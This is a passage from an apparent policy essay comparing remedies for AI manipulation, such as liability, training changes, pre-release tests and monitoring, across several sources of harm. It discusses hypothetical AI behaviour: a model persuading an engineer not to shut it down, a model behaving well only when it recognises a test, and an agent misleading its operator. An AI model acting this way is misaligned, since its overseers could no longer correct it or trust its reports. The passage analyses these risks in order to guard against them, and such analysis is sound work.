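Neither test clearly covers a Google engineer who relies on a persuasive model. The manipulation test is about people outside the company. The misalignment test is about evading basic oversight, which could include persuading the overseer, but it doesn't mention persuasion. A model might score low on stealth and still be very good at persuading an engineer not to switch it off yet.

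The lack of misbehaviour rates in the misuse column is also odd, because in Google DeepMind's own experiments the model sometimes used manipulative tactics without being asked to. The misuse section has no obvious place for such behaviour.

OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside weapons, cyber attacks and model autonomy until April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework and removed persuasion. The company said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. This is defensible if persuasion mostly does diffuse harm, because a framework for catastrophes is poorly suited to that kind of harm. But it makes it easier to release a model without anyone measuring how persuasive it is.

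The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a document companies can sign to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. It names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber attacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It describes harmful manipulation as strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour that targets large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. An operator who decides whether to shut down an AI system could plausibly be such a decision-maker, but the Code lists manipulation and loss of control separately, as Google does.

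### Six remedies and four sources

The table below compares six kinds of remedy across the four possible sources of the bedtime plea. The verdicts are inferences from the evidence on each remedy, since hardly anyone has compared them directly.

| Remedy | Manipulation by design | Learned manipulation | Goal-directed manipulation | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure** | Exposes hidden aims but not open pressure | Partial, because the company may not know the tactic | Fails, because the company doesn't know the aim | Fails, because fraudsters won't disclose |
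| **Design bans** | Work for the tactics they list | Miss unplanned tactics unless they cover effects | Miss them | Add little, since fraud is already illegal |
| **Liability** | Works, and designers leave evidence | Works if the law looks at effects or foreseeability | May come too late | Works against developers with weak safeguards, less well against fraudsters |
| **Changed training objectives** | Add little if the company wants the result | Work best here, though imperfectly | Uncertain | Add little, because users can give new instructions |
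| **Pre-release tests** | Work on the finished product | Work if test users include vulnerable ones | Weak if the model recognises the test | Work for schemes that testers think of |
| **Monitoring** | Works if outsiders see the results | Works for patterns across many users | Works if it is quick and independent | Works on the company's own service, not on copies elsewhere |

### Where disclosure and design bans stop

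Disclosure suits the hidden-influence account, which holds that manipulation is wrong because it is concealed. A shop that admits its countdown timer is fake no longer deceives customers. But disclosure doesn't stop guilt trips. Users of companion apps know they are talking to software, and the apps' pleas to stay still keep them there. Disclosure also doesn't help when a system misleads people for its own ends, because its makers can't disclose an aim they haven't discovered.

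Disclosure could help with learned manipulation if companies published what they reward their chatbots for, as Vargiu and Nai propose. A company may not know which tactics its chatbot has learned, but it does know what it rewarded. A parent or a regulator would learn more from "We reward this assistant for long conversations" than from a label identifying the assistant as a machine.

A ban on named designs is the most reliable remedy where it applies. The regulator doesn't have to prove that a pre-ticked box changed anyone's mind, and a company can check its own pages against the list in an afternoon. But the list only covers tricks that somebody has already noticed. When Williams and colleagues filtered one harmful behaviour out of the training data, their chatbot learned another. A regulator that adds patterns one at a time could have the same problem, even if it can add them quickly.

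Broader clauses are meant to cover tactics missing from the list. The Digital Fairness Act would ban any interface "likely" to manipulate. European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* reports that Apple, Google, TikTok and others told the Commission that existing law already covers these harms. Domínguez de Olazábal partly agrees, but says the practices spread anyway because regulators had to prove unfairness in each case through complex assessments. The broad clause would bring back that difficulty for any unlisted tactic.

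Consumer law also protects only consumers. The shutdown operator doesn't buy anything from the system she supervises, so neither the Digital Fairness Act nor the FTC's case law on subscriptions would help her.

### Liability and the incentive to look

In principle, liability can cover every source of manipulation, because someone always built, sold or used the system. How well it prevents harm depends on how the law treats ignorance. A company that is liable only for tactics it knew about has a reason not to look for them. It has a financial reason to look if it is liable for a tactic's effects, or for what it should have foreseen.

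Suppose a company could study its own chatbot for $2 million, and there is a 10% chance that the chatbot has learned a tactic that would lead to $100 million in damages. If the company must pay whether or not it knew about the tactic, it should expect to lose $10 million by not looking, so the study is worth doing. If it must pay only when it knew, it loses nothing by not looking. The "objective or effect" wording of the AI Act and California's refusal to let companies argue in their defense that an AI system acted autonomously both give the company a reason to do the study.

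This reasoning works for companion chatbots and investment apps, where harm comes in many separate cases and courts can set damages for each. It works badly for a system that persuades its operators to leave it running and then causes a disaster. The damages could exceed anything the company owns, and they would come too late to prevent the disaster. Insurance or compulsory checks before release would be needed to make the company face that cost earlier.

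### Changing what the system learns

Spain's data-protection and competition authorities, the AEPD and CNMC, write in *Addictive Design and Digital Platforms* that the concern arises "when engagement becomes the objective". They mean the company's objective, but a safety researcher could accept the same description, because for a system trained on engagement that objective is nearly the same as the training signal.

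Changing the training signal addresses the cause of learned manipulation. A company could stop rewarding session length, lower the weight of thumbs-up ratings, or use the path-specific objectives that Farquhar and colleagues proposed. This would help the lonely user and the safety researcher equally, since neither wants the system to be rewarded for influencing people's moods. It would probably reduce engagement, as it did in Carroll and colleagues' simulation. Few companies will accept that while their competitors don't, which is an argument for a rule that binds all of them.

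Such a rule would be hard to write. Regulators rarely see training signals, and a company can get much the same result by choosing the finished version that people use longest. A workable rule might forbid companies to train or select models based on how much time minors spend with them, and require companies to keep records of every signal they use. Those records would also provide the evidence that the lawsuits over companion chatbots lack.

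Changing the training signal is a less dependable remedy for a system with aims of its own. Training such a system to stop manipulating its testers could end the manipulation or lead the system to manipulate only where testers aren't looking.

### Why a capability threshold misses a steady pull

Google's manipulation threshold and an engagement ban address different problems. If an assistant with 500 million daily users learned to prolong each person's conversation by three minutes, those users would together lose 25 million hours a day. The assistant would still be far below Google's threshold, because nobody's beliefs would have changed substantially and the setting isn't high-stakes. Lowering the threshold wouldn't fix this, because it measures how much a model can influence each person, and the harm here comes from the number of people.

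Google's framework also lets the company consider what other public models can do. If a rival's model is as capable and has weaker safeguards, releasing Google's adds less risk. Each step of that reasoning is sound, but if ten companies apply it to ten equally persuasive models, each can conclude that its own makes little difference, even though the public talks to all ten.

Capability thresholds suit misuse. A fraudster or a propaganda office will try to get the most out of a model, so its maximum ability is the right thing to measure. Ordinary users are affected by what the model does by default, which tests would have to measure separately.

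### Tests before release, monitoring after

Pre-release tests can serve both ethicists and safety researchers if they measure both whether a model can manipulate people and whether it tends to. DarkBench measures the tendency, and Google DeepMind's hidden-goal trial comes close to testing what safety researchers want to know. The KIDS Act's risk assessments would need similar experiments, with simulated children who return every day for weeks.

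Rare behaviour is the main problem. If an agent misleads its operator in one task out of 10,000, the chance of seeing this at least once in *n* tests is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, which is about 26% for 3,000 tests and reaches 95% at about 30,000. If the agent carries out a million tasks a day, the same rate produces about 100 cases daily. Monitoring after release therefore finds behaviour that affordable testing would miss, provided that someone is looking and the first case doesn't cause a disaster.

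Monitoring also requires companies to read what people tell their chatbots, and a system that flags lonely users to protect them holds the information needed to exploit them. Google lists monitoring as a safeguard against both misuse and misalignment. The privacy objection is much stronger for misuse, where the company watches its customers, than for misalignment, where it mostly watches its own agents. A company could reduce the problem by publishing counts and letting an outside auditor check a sample, instead of keeping everyone's conversations for its own staff.

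### One definition and several thresholds

Changing a system's objectives, testing its habits, monitoring it, and assigning liability for its effects help both ethicists and safety researchers, because none of these remedies requires identifying a person who planned a manipulative tactic. Off switches and lists of banned designs mainly help ethicists. Capability thresholds mainly address misuse, and limits on what an agent may do without approval mainly address goal-directed manipulation.

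Remedies that serve both fields depend on recognising manipulation, so a regulator would benefit from sharing a definition with safety researchers. Current definitions differ. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids manipulation regardless of how much harm it does, the AI Act requires significant harm, and Google's framework requires severe harm and substantial changes in belief. A company can truthfully report that its model is far below its safety framework's manipulation threshold while its product's interface violates Article 25.

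The definition by El-Sayed and colleagues would work fairly well as a shared definition, because it applies to a reply regardless of who wanted it. A consumer authority could then use a developer's test results, and a safety team could learn from complaints about subscriptions. The AI Act already comes close to such a definition because it refers to effects.

Laws and frameworks should share a definition of manipulation, but each should state how much harm it requires. With a single threshold, regulators would either ignore tricks that cost someone ten dollars or treat every one as a systemic risk. Speed limits already combine a common measure with different thresholds, since everyone measures speed the same way but the limit is lower outside a school than on a motorway.

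A broad shared definition will catch some innocent conduct. That is tolerable in a test, where a false alarm wastes some staff time, but much less so in a ban with fines of 7% of turnover. Regulators could use the broad definition to decide what companies must measure and report, and keep outright bans for listed tactics and proven harm.
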